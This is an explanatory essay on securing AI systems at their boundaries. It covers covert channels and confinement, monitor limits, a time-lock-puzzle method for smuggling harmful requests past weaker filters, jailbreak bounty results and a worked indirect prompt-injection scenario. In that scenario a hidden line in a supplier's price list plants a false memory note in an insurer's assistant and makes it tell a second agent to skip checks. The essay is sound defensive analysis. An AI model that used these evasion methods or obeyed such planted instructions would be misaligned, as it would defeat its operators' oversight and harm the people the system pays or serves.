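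The enclosure is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best existing ones, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. They also estimate that encrypting the fast links between accelerators would take about 3 per cent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100. As of their report, flexHEG was a proposal with a prototype that measured power use, not a working system.

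Some of the guarantees they hope for are simpler to provide than others. Encryption can enforce limits on which chips may receive data. Establishing from outside what a computation is for is much harder, since each accelerator on its own may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The processor would have to follow data between accelerators, read their memory, or rely on descriptions from the developer that it can check. So even if each chip is treated as a black box, verifying what the cluster is doing can require a good deal of interpretation.

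### Containment among practitioners

Some organisations already treat the model as untrustworthy. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecoms, defence, banking, energy and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to achieve this. Some relied on measuring results, some on engineering discipline and staged testing, and some on keeping errors within statistical bounds. The fourth approach, which Bosch and colleagues call "containment-based trust", treats the model as fundamentally untrusted and puts the trust in the architecture around it.

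The clearest example came from the head of a government's digital platform, which handles the personal data of millions of citizens. His team masks that data before it reaches the model and restricts the model's answers to documented sources. About 94 per cent of the development staff used generative AI every day while the rules for using it were still unfinished. Bosch and colleagues think this containment made such heavy use tolerable in the meantime.

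An architect in defence surveillance described keeping factual data in a conventional, predictable part of the system and using the language model only to interpret it, so the facts should stay the same even if the wording of an answer varies. The separation protected the facts, but a prompt injection in an internal test still got his system to "talk about puppies instead of ships". The only remedy he could offer was a full reset that erased everything the system had learned.

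A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to generate code and another to generate its guardrails, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on one AI system to catch another's mistakes, so it doesn't give Anderson's kind of guarantee. The term "containment" in the interviews covers both fixed restrictions and checks by a second AI system.

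Bosch and colleagues name cost as the main drawback, because containment can require duplicate models, separate data stores and more complicated infrastructure. Their study shows why experienced people choose this approach, but it did not measure whether the resulting systems have fewer incidents than others.

### Changing the model without changing the check

For an ordinary business, the main advantage of a boundary check may be that it keeps working when the model is replaced, even with one from another vendor. The insurer can also test its payment tool thoroughly without running a model. A probe, by contrast, is fitted to one network. After an update, the same activations may represent something different, so someone has to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it.

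Petrie and Aarne claim a similar advantage in hardware. Because the interlock requires little knowledge of an accelerator's internals, engineers could adapt it to new chips more quickly, and chip designers would have to share less information.

A volume cap, however, depends on the size of what it protects, so an owner who replaces a one-terabyte model with one a tenth as large has to tighten the cap or accept that the model could be stolen in much less time. And although a fixed rule still holds after an update, a more capable model may be able to do more harm within it. The insurer's limit would still stop a payment of £2,001, but a more capable assistant under an attacker's control might be better at splitting one fraud into many small claims.

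### Volume, destination and permission

In all these examples, the guarantee concerns something a simple mechanism can read directly: a volume, such as an amount of money or data; a destination, such as the payee of a claim or the chip that may decrypt a message; or a permission, such as whether a program may change a file. Guarding the boundary can succeed where someone can define the harm in one of these terms and still leave the system useful.

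Guarding the boundary is well suited to stopping the theft of a whole set of weights, because no legitimate answer is anywhere near that large. It is not well suited to stopping the theft of a password, which is small enough to hide in ordinary answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method for detecting secret data hidden in a model's replies. Some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 replies. That rate is too slow for stealing weights in bulk, but at 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a dozen long answers.

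A thief may also not need access to the weights, only answers that the model is supposed to send. Shah and colleagues recommend putting the weights behind a narrow, hardened interface, but point out that someone who queries a model for long enough can recover approximate weights or details of its design, and might train an imitation on its answers.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a very small message can help a model. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted a problem, asked the larger model Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised it using the answers, which totalled ten bits. On geometry problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku then got 37 per cent right, compared with 28 per cent when it answered its own questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from having another try, and on a set of competition mathematics problems Opus's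 answers did not help at all. Still, any cap on message size that left a model useful would also let ten bits through.

When harm depends on what a message means, the boundary needs a different kind of check, one that interprets content. Anthropic uses both kinds. It lists bandwidth controls as protection for the weights and, separately, classifiers that read inputs and outputs to block a narrow class of harmful information. The SL5 draft also requires screening all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues are much less confident about this screening than about the cap. They call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best available measures insufficient against sophisticated opponents.

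The insurer's loss in March was of this kind. The payment was wrong because the invoice was inflated, and nobody could tell that from the amount, the payee or the assistant's permission to pay claims.

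## Whether a check at the boundary can recognise harm

To stop the inflated invoice, a check would have had to recognise that the claim was dishonest, just as a check on replies has to recognise a leaked secret or instructions for making a poison. Computer scientists studied what an outside check can establish in such cases long before language models existed, and some of their results are discouraging. But filters for language models have done better in tests than those results might suggest.

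### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can deny the program access to everything else, but it has to see the data it works on. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that leaks generally leave no sign, so they are harder to discover than bad calculations, which leave wrong answers as evidence.

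He sorted the escape routes into three groups. The program can use storage, for example by writing the data to a file that its owner reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the owner must receive and could contain a coded message. Or it can use a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry information reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

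The insurer's payments are a legitimate channel. An amount between one penny and £2,000 can take 200,000 values, so each payment could carry up to 17.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 200,000) to a payee who knew the code. If the payment tool accepted only multiples of £10, there would be 200 possible values, and each payment could carry at most 7.6 bits. Lampson likewise expected that restricting the form of a bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

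To eliminate the leak, the customer has to decide everything the program puts into the channel. Lampson called this masking. For a bill, the customer works out the price from the supplier's published rates, and the supplier can refuse the job. The insurer could do something similar by having an ordinary program calculate each payment from a price list. The assistant could then no longer hide information in the amount, but it might still choose when to pay, and the timing would be another channel.

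Covert channels need more drastic treatment. The operating system might slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses, so that its effect on the machine follows a pattern the customer has chosen. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, so for customers who can accept some leakage he suggested only limiting how much the channels can carry. The upload cap on model weights follows the same reasoning. He thought every channel could be blocked in principle, but someone would first have to list them all, and he saw no rigorous way to do that for a system of even moderate complexity.

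Lampson also required a confined program to keep no information from one call to the next. The claims assistant carried a note from January to March, so it would have failed that requirement.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of talk slides, lists the conditions the theorem assumes. The monitor gets control at every event that matters to the rule, and nobody can tamper with it. It judges each run by that run alone and rejects a run based on what has happened so far.

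In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone later. A policy is a set of permitted runs, each of which is a sequence of events. If a safety property permits a run, it also permits every shorter run that begins the same way. "No payment exceeds £2,000" is a safety property. So is a cap on the daily total, which the monitor can check by adding up earlier payments. "Every honest customer is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because the money may still arrive however long a customer has waited, so there is no step at which the monitor can detect a violation.

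Secrecy falls outside the theorem's limits for another reason. Suppose the insurer keeps a confidential flag on customers it suspects of fraud. A flagged customer asks whether their claim is still under review, and the assistant replies "yes". This reply reveals nothing if the assistant says "yes" to everybody, but it reveals the flag if the assistant says "yes" to flagged customers and "no" to the rest. In the second case, the reply leaks one bit of information if half of customers are flagged.

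Suppose two versions of an assistant both answer "yes" to a customer, but only one bases its answer on a secret flag. A monitor that sees only this exchange has to treat the two versions alike. The "yes" is a leak if the assistant would have answered differently had the flag been different. No single run can show a violation of the rule that replies must not depend on the flag, because the rule concerns a whole set of possible runs.

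The insurer can still enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, for example that the assistant may not read the flag while it deals with a customer, but this also rules out harmless uses of the flag. Or it can run the assistant twice on the same letter, switching the flag between runs but keeping the random choices the same, and compare the replies. This requires more than watching one run, but it doesn't require looking inside the model.

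The theorem also gives no reason to prefer internal monitoring, because a probe that reads activations during one run, and halts the run if they look bad, is the same kind of monitor and has the same limit. Internal monitoring does provide more events to write rules about, such as the moment when the assistant reads the flag.

The later paper *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. The insurer's payment tool can refuse a payment, but it can't stop a deadline from passing. Some other monitors can remove or insert actions as well as halt the program, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Schneider's theorem therefore applies to one common kind of guard, not to every possible check at a boundary.

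### Hiding meaning from a filter

A monitor of this kind also has to distinguish forbidden events from permitted ones. This is easy when enforcing a payment limit, but it is often the hardest part of checking language. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about a text's form, such as a ban on listed words, from rules about its meaning. They argue that no filter can fully enforce rules about meaning.

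Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument concerns programs, which many language models can write. According to Rice's theorem of 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can tell in every case whether a program is malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the difficulty of detecting viruses as evidence that the problem is still real. However, people use virus scanners every day, so a detector can be worth having even though it misses some viruses.

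Their other main result concerns disguised text. A user can ask a model to transform its answer by a rule that the user can reverse, such as encryption. The user can still recover the meaning, so a filter that forbids the plain answer should also forbid the transformed one. But for any permitted sentence, some rule would turn a forbidden text into it. If the filter has no information about which rules the user knows, it can't exclude the possibility that the sentence is a forbidden text in disguise, so it can block every such text only by forbidding everything.

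The proof assumes that the model can carry out whatever transformation the user describes. In 2023 models often made mistakes at such tasks, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to remove that obstacle. The proof also assumes that the filter judges the output without knowing the transformation. This assumption is easier to challenge, because the user usually has to explain the transformation in a prompt, which the operator can read. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover a check that sees the prompt and the reply together. They did not study methods that read a model's internal representations, but doubted that those could offer guarantees.

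Even a check that sees both sides of a conversation can miss harm when a user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only the replies "yes" and "no" still lets a user extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, unless something also restricts the questions. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 questions. Assembling a text from larger parts is quicker, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and people who know that much usually need less help.

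Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of computer security. They recommend relying more on measures such as access controls, which limit which users and data sources can reach which tools, but they do not call for internal monitoring.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) come closer to the critics' view in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, claiming that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that black-box access to the model is not enough. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts and has significantly less computing time than the model. They consider this the realistic case because an operator whose filter was as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model, or else would have to ask who checks the filter.

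The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing to solve, and which extra computers cannot speed up much. In the usual version, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*:

*r*<sup>(2<sup>*t*</sup>)</sup> mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two primes, and the puzzle's maker knows them and can use them to take a shortcut. For example, suppose *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone to find from *n*, and *t* can be as large as the maker likes.

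In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model makes random choices as it writes, so the attacker can use these digits to determine the choices of a model writing a harmless-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

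The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter has to let through a large variety of innocent prompts. Its most important limitation is that it only proves such filters fail for *some* model. Ball and colleagues construct that model themselves, give it the ability to look for hidden puzzles, and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. In their defence, they cite a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

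A related theorem shows that even a filter with far more computing time fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key. An operator like the insurer, which buys its model from an outside company, could face this attack, because someone who sabotaged the model before delivery could have given it such a key.

In the main theorem, the model replies in plain language, so an output filter might still catch the reply. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But in this proof the harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take any realistic computer far too long to solve. Only an imaginary judge, who stands for what happens in the world, can tell that the output is harmful. A criminal who wanted a poison recipe couldn't read it in the output either. The result fits better with plans whose damage becomes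 apparent only when someone carries them out, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan to cut costs that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client.

None of these theorems shows that a monitor inside the model would succeed where the filter fails. They are worst-case results that rule out a filter that catches everything, so operators cannot expect a guarantee about meaning like the one a payment limit gives about money. A filter could still stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts people actually make, but that percentage has to be measured.

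### Rare harm and repeated attempts

Even a very accurate filter can be hard to use when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter detects 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It catches 99 harmful requests but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If an insurer used a filter with the same error rates on 10,000 claims, of which 200 were inflated, about 95 per cent of the alarms would be real.

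| Setting | Harmful cases | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 10 million requests | 100 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Same chatbot, false-alarm rate cut to 0.001% | 100 | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| Insurer, 10,000 claims | 200 | 198 | about 10 | 95% |

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the system handles a flagged request. If the chatbot declines to answer, one harmless request in a thousand goes unanswered, which many operators would accept. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent users.

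Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who repeats one trick may fail every time, and one who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 tries.

An operator can limit an attacker's tries by closing accounts. If it closes an account at the third alarm, an attacker with one account has about a 3 per cent chance of getting a harmful request through first. But an innocent person who sends 1,000 requests sets off one false alarm on average, and if these alarms occur independently, about 8 per cent of such people would set off three or more and lose their accounts. The attacker can also open new accounts, so the policy works best where accounts are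 hard to get.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter reads the model's input and another reads its output, and both are themselves language models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They then used a model without safety training to generate examples of both kinds, added translated, reworded and disguised versions, and trained the filters on all of them.

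After each token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. This largely answers the complaint that output filters act only once the harmful text exists, although the user keeps whatever appeared before the cut. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input filter to block requests that set up a code for the reply. The disguises in the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues would normally have to pass the boundary in such requests.

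The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and it is universal if it works for the great majority of questions in a field. To test a prototype, Anthropic gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

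However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for practical use. One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the output. The filter had classified the output correctly, but the system around it broke Anderson's first requirement, that everything must pass through the check.

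A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was more practical. Anthropic's article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, of which 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so they most affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

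If the 0.38-point increase held across 10 million requests, there would be about 38,000 extra refusals. A success rate of 4.4 per cent would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. The block rate depends on which attacks the testers chose to generate, so it doesn't predict how well the filters would block new ones.

Anthropic then put a version protected by the filters online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The successful approaches included coded text, the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had analysed in theory. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes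 the next generation of these filters, identifies checking replies in isolation as a source of vulnerabilities. The new filters read each reply together with the preceding conversation, and the system also includes classifiers that read activations.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success in the first test, since a method that worked for some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Nine reports did answer more than six of the ten questions by a lower standard that required only half the detail. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon, so a partial jailbreak would leave them stuck. This is plausible for long and difficult projects, but it doesn't apply where a single answer does the damage, as when a model reveals a password.

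### A comparison across companies

*AI Security Leaderboard*, by contrast, compares the protection that different companies offer. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the companies' models in June and July 2026. It collected 67 known building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. FAR.AI first tried each combination on small sets of harmful requests, then tried the successful ones on the full set of 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a field.

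| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The true numbers may be higher, because in a hand-checked sample the automated graders missed about 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and counted only about 2 per cent of the failures as successes. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

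A result of zero is impressive, but it doesn't rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true proportion could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be up to 300,000 working jailbreaks, if the sample was representative.

The comparison is also weak evidence about filters in particular, because it tests each company's whole set of defences, which can include the model's own safety training and monitors on its reasoning or activations. *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, and recommends text filters as only one layer because attackers can often get around them. Sharma and colleagues did separate the layers on a sample of prompts from their first test, and most of the protection in that sample came from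 the filters at the boundary. The model's safety training reduced the success rate only from about 16 to 14 per cent. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

Many published filters have failed adaptive testing, in which attackers adjust their attempts to a particular defence. FAR.AI left such testing out of its comparison because of the expense, but noted that it can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

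### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of filters generally don't claim that filters are impossible to beat. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get through take far more effort to find when the filters are running. It also says the February demonstration was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the filters when it found a weakness.

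Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect on long projects with a simple model. Their most successful participant obtained detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they suppose that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker doesn't retry. A single universal jailbreak gets an attacker past most of the steps, so the one found in February matters more than its share of the attempts suggests.

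Making a model harder to break deters people with little time or skill more than it deters a government. It also helps less if a competitor's model is easier to break, because someone who gives up on the first model can take the same question to the second. FAR.AI estimated that the cost of breaking the leading models varied more than a hundredfold. A company's filters may therefore keep its own model from causing harm without doing much to prevent that harm.

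The defenders are right that the theorems do not determine how well a filter performs on average, and in tests, good filters have stopped most attempts of the kinds tried. For the insurer, whose losses are capped and whose fraud is fairly common, such a filter could easily be worth its cost. The same performance is much less reassuring where a single successful attempt in 10 million requests could kill many people.

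All of these measurements come from chat. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, claims that filtering inputs and outputs "covers" a model that keeps nothing between requests, but not an agent with memory and tools. The claim about simple models is too generous, because a participant in the February demonstration got past both the input and output filters. Neither Anthropic's tests nor FAR.AI's measured how well filters protect agents.

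## Whether a complex AI system has a boundary to guard

In the tests by Anthropic and FAR.AI, a person typed a question and a model answered it, so there was little doubt about where to put a filter. The claims assistant is harder to guard because a stranger's text can also reach it through an enclosed document, the document store, its own notes or a message from the second agent. Security researchers call a prompt injection that arrives this way "indirect".

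### A hidden line moves through the insurer

Suppose this time the customers are honest and the attacker is a plumbing firm. In January the firm sends the insurer its new price list. In white type, the firm has included an instruction for any software that reads the list to record the firm as a verified supplier whose invoices need no comparison. The insurer's scanning software files the list in the document store. The insurer filters what customers write to the assistant, but no customer has written anything yet, so the filter doesn't run.

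In February a customer writes about a burst pipe that the firm repaired. The filter checks her letter and rightly lets it through. The assistant then searches the store for documents about the firm and adds the price list, including the hidden line, to the text the model is processing. The hidden line therefore reaches the model from the insurer's own files, which are behind the filter.

The assistant follows the line and notes in its memory that the firm is a verified supplier whose prices need no check. The note is in the model's own words and contains nothing hidden. An employee could have written the same words for good reasons, so even a filter on the memory would have little basis for flagging it.

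In April another customer submits one of the firm's invoices, padded by £600. The assistant finds its note and tells the second agent to skip the comparison. The second agent has never seen the price list, and it is supposed to take instructions from the assistant. The insurer pays. A check on the two customers' prompts would have correctly passed both.

A scan of every incoming file might have caught the line in January, but not reliably. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also explains why prompt injection may be a permanent problem.

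### Instructions and data in one stream

Older attacks also disguised instructions as data, and programmers learned to stop them. Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of an SQL command into a web page field, such as the box for a claim number. A carelessly written program pastes this text into its own command, and the database runs the result. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from the claim number, so the database cannot treat anything in the box as an instruction. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010, and safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches and leaks.

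He argues that language models offer no equivalent fix, because they process everything in the prompt the same way when they predict the next token. Developers can mark which parts are data, or train the model to give its real instructions priority. Either measure makes attacks harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves, as the plumbing firm did with the assistant. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a language model, and wants them to limit what it can do once it is confused. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

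*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, is more pessimistic. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that LLMs dissolve the boundaries that security requires. An agent repeats a cycle similar to OODA (observe, orient, decide, act), which was developed for fighter pilots, and they find openings for an attacker at every stage. A web page can mislead the agent as it observes, poisoned training data may have shaped it months earlier, and even a tool's description can carry an injection. Memory makes the problem worse, because a summary of old conversations includes the injection, while deleting the conversations also erases everything else the agent knew.

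This slogan is right about the inside of a prompt, but there is still a boundary between the model and the document store. Ordinary software fetches the price list, writes the note and delivers the message to the second agent, and it could run a check before each of these steps.

The essay also claims that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader commented that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable even though they depend on unreliable people. That seems right, provided that whatever does the checking is more reliable than what it checks.

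### Agents that are safe one at a time

Securing each agent separately would not have protected the insurer. The second agent skipped a comparison when the agent in charge told it to, and no one would write a rule against that for the second agent alone.

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents. A planning agent reads an outside email that contains a hidden instruction, then asks a data agent for the addresses of the company's staff. A third agent sends phishing messages to those addresses. Supplying addresses and sending messages are these agents' normal jobs, so the query and the emails look ordinary individually. Only the path connecting them to the outside email reveals the attack.

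Agents can also cause harm together without any outsider interfering with them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate although they should not. A standard worry about collusion is that pricing agents will keep prices high. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents that exchange free-form text could hide messages in it. Testing one agent on its own can't reveal these failures, because they arise from how the agents interact.

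### A check at every crossing

Defenders of an opaque model can accept all of this and still decline to look inside it. They propose putting a check wherever data passes from one component to another.

A simple rule of this kind came out of an online exchange between Willison, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's first filter test, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. After reading the price list, the assistant could do only what the plumbing firm is allowed to do, so it could not write to its memory. But the firm isn't allowed to order payments either, and almost every claim includes an invoice from some outsider, so the assistant could hardly ever pay anyone.

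Information-flow control is less drastic. It labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks only the uses that the labels forbid. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on stopping prompt injection by design.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no letters, web pages or tool results. It writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as an amount or a date, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. It gives each value a label recording where it came from and who may read it, and anything calculated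 from that value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy written as code. If the policy forbids the call, the software blocks it or prompts the user.

Separating the two models isn't enough without the labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the program, but can replace Bob's address with their own, and the program would then send them the document. The policy prevents this by letting the program send the document only to people who already have permission to read it.

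*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets a single model adjust its plan in response to what it finds. Once the model reads a tool result labelled as untrusted, FIDES treats whatever the model writes next as untrusted too, and the policy can block tools such as payments. To avoid that, FIDES can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents, or have a second, isolated model answer a narrow question about them. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

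In CaMeL, the April claim might produce this program:

1. Look up the customer's policy and bank account.
2. Have the quarantined model list the items and prices on the invoice.
3. Compare them with the insurer's own price list.
4. Pay the lower total to the account on record.
5. Write to the customer.

| Value | Source on its label | What a sensible policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Insurer's records | It may receive the payment |
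| Items and prices billed | Plumbing firm's invoice | They may enter the comparison, but may not set a payment alone |
| Standard prices | Insurer's records | They may cap the payment |
| Anything in the firm's price list | Plumbing firm | It may inform the comparison, but may not change the list of verified suppliers |

The hidden line now achieves very little. In February the quarantined model might still follow it, but that model cannot write to the memory and can at most return false items or prices. If the program stores something from the price list, the label keeps it out of the list of verified suppliers. In April the comparison is a step in a program that the privileged model wrote before any model read the invoice, so nothing on the invoice can remove that step. The insurer would refuse the extra £600 if the firm had inflated its prices. If the firm had billed for hours that nobody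 worked, the insurer would probably pay, because a label shows that a number came from the plumber but not whether it is true.

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. Provable security means that no injected text can cause an action the policy forbids, however the attacker words it. That is a far better guarantee than any text filter can give, and the drop in completed tasks is modest. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES could complete a broad range of tasks with its guarantees in place.

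CaMeL is poorly suited to some tasks, however. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the privileged model has to plan without access to the email's contents. The researchers also wrote their own policies for a fixed set of tools, and a company with hundreds of changing tools would have to write many more.

### Zero trust and the "agentic insider"

AI companies now recommend some version of this reply to their customers. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which introduces a guide for businesses, assumes that a breach has already happened. It recommends cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, and protection of agents' memory against poisoning. The guide has three tiers for organisations of different maturity, and eight implementation phases. According to *Zero Trust for AI Agents* (2026), an article by the data-security vendor Varonis, the guide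 opens by saying that perimeter-based defences "can't keep up with modern threats".

Anthropic still includes input and output checks among the controls in the guide. But it shares the worry about agents that misuse legitimate permissions, and wants monitoring that accounts for attacks that succeed through persistence.

Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) similarly advises companies to limit every agent to the access its role requires, monitor everything it does and how it communicates, and keep out of their systems any agent they can't monitor. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026), Microsoft's vice president for identity and network access, announced products for containing what the company calls the "agentic insider". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes his central principle: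 "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." The controls have to sit outside the model, where it can't bypass or tamper with them. Resistance to bypass and resistance to tampering are two of the three requirements that Anderson set for a reference monitor in 1972.

Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, describes a case similar to the insurer's. An agent that handles expenses reads a hidden instruction in an outside document and attempts something unrelated to expenses. The system detects the higher risk and changes the agent's permissions. It might let the agent keep reading data but not write it, require a person's approval for important steps, or shut the agent down.

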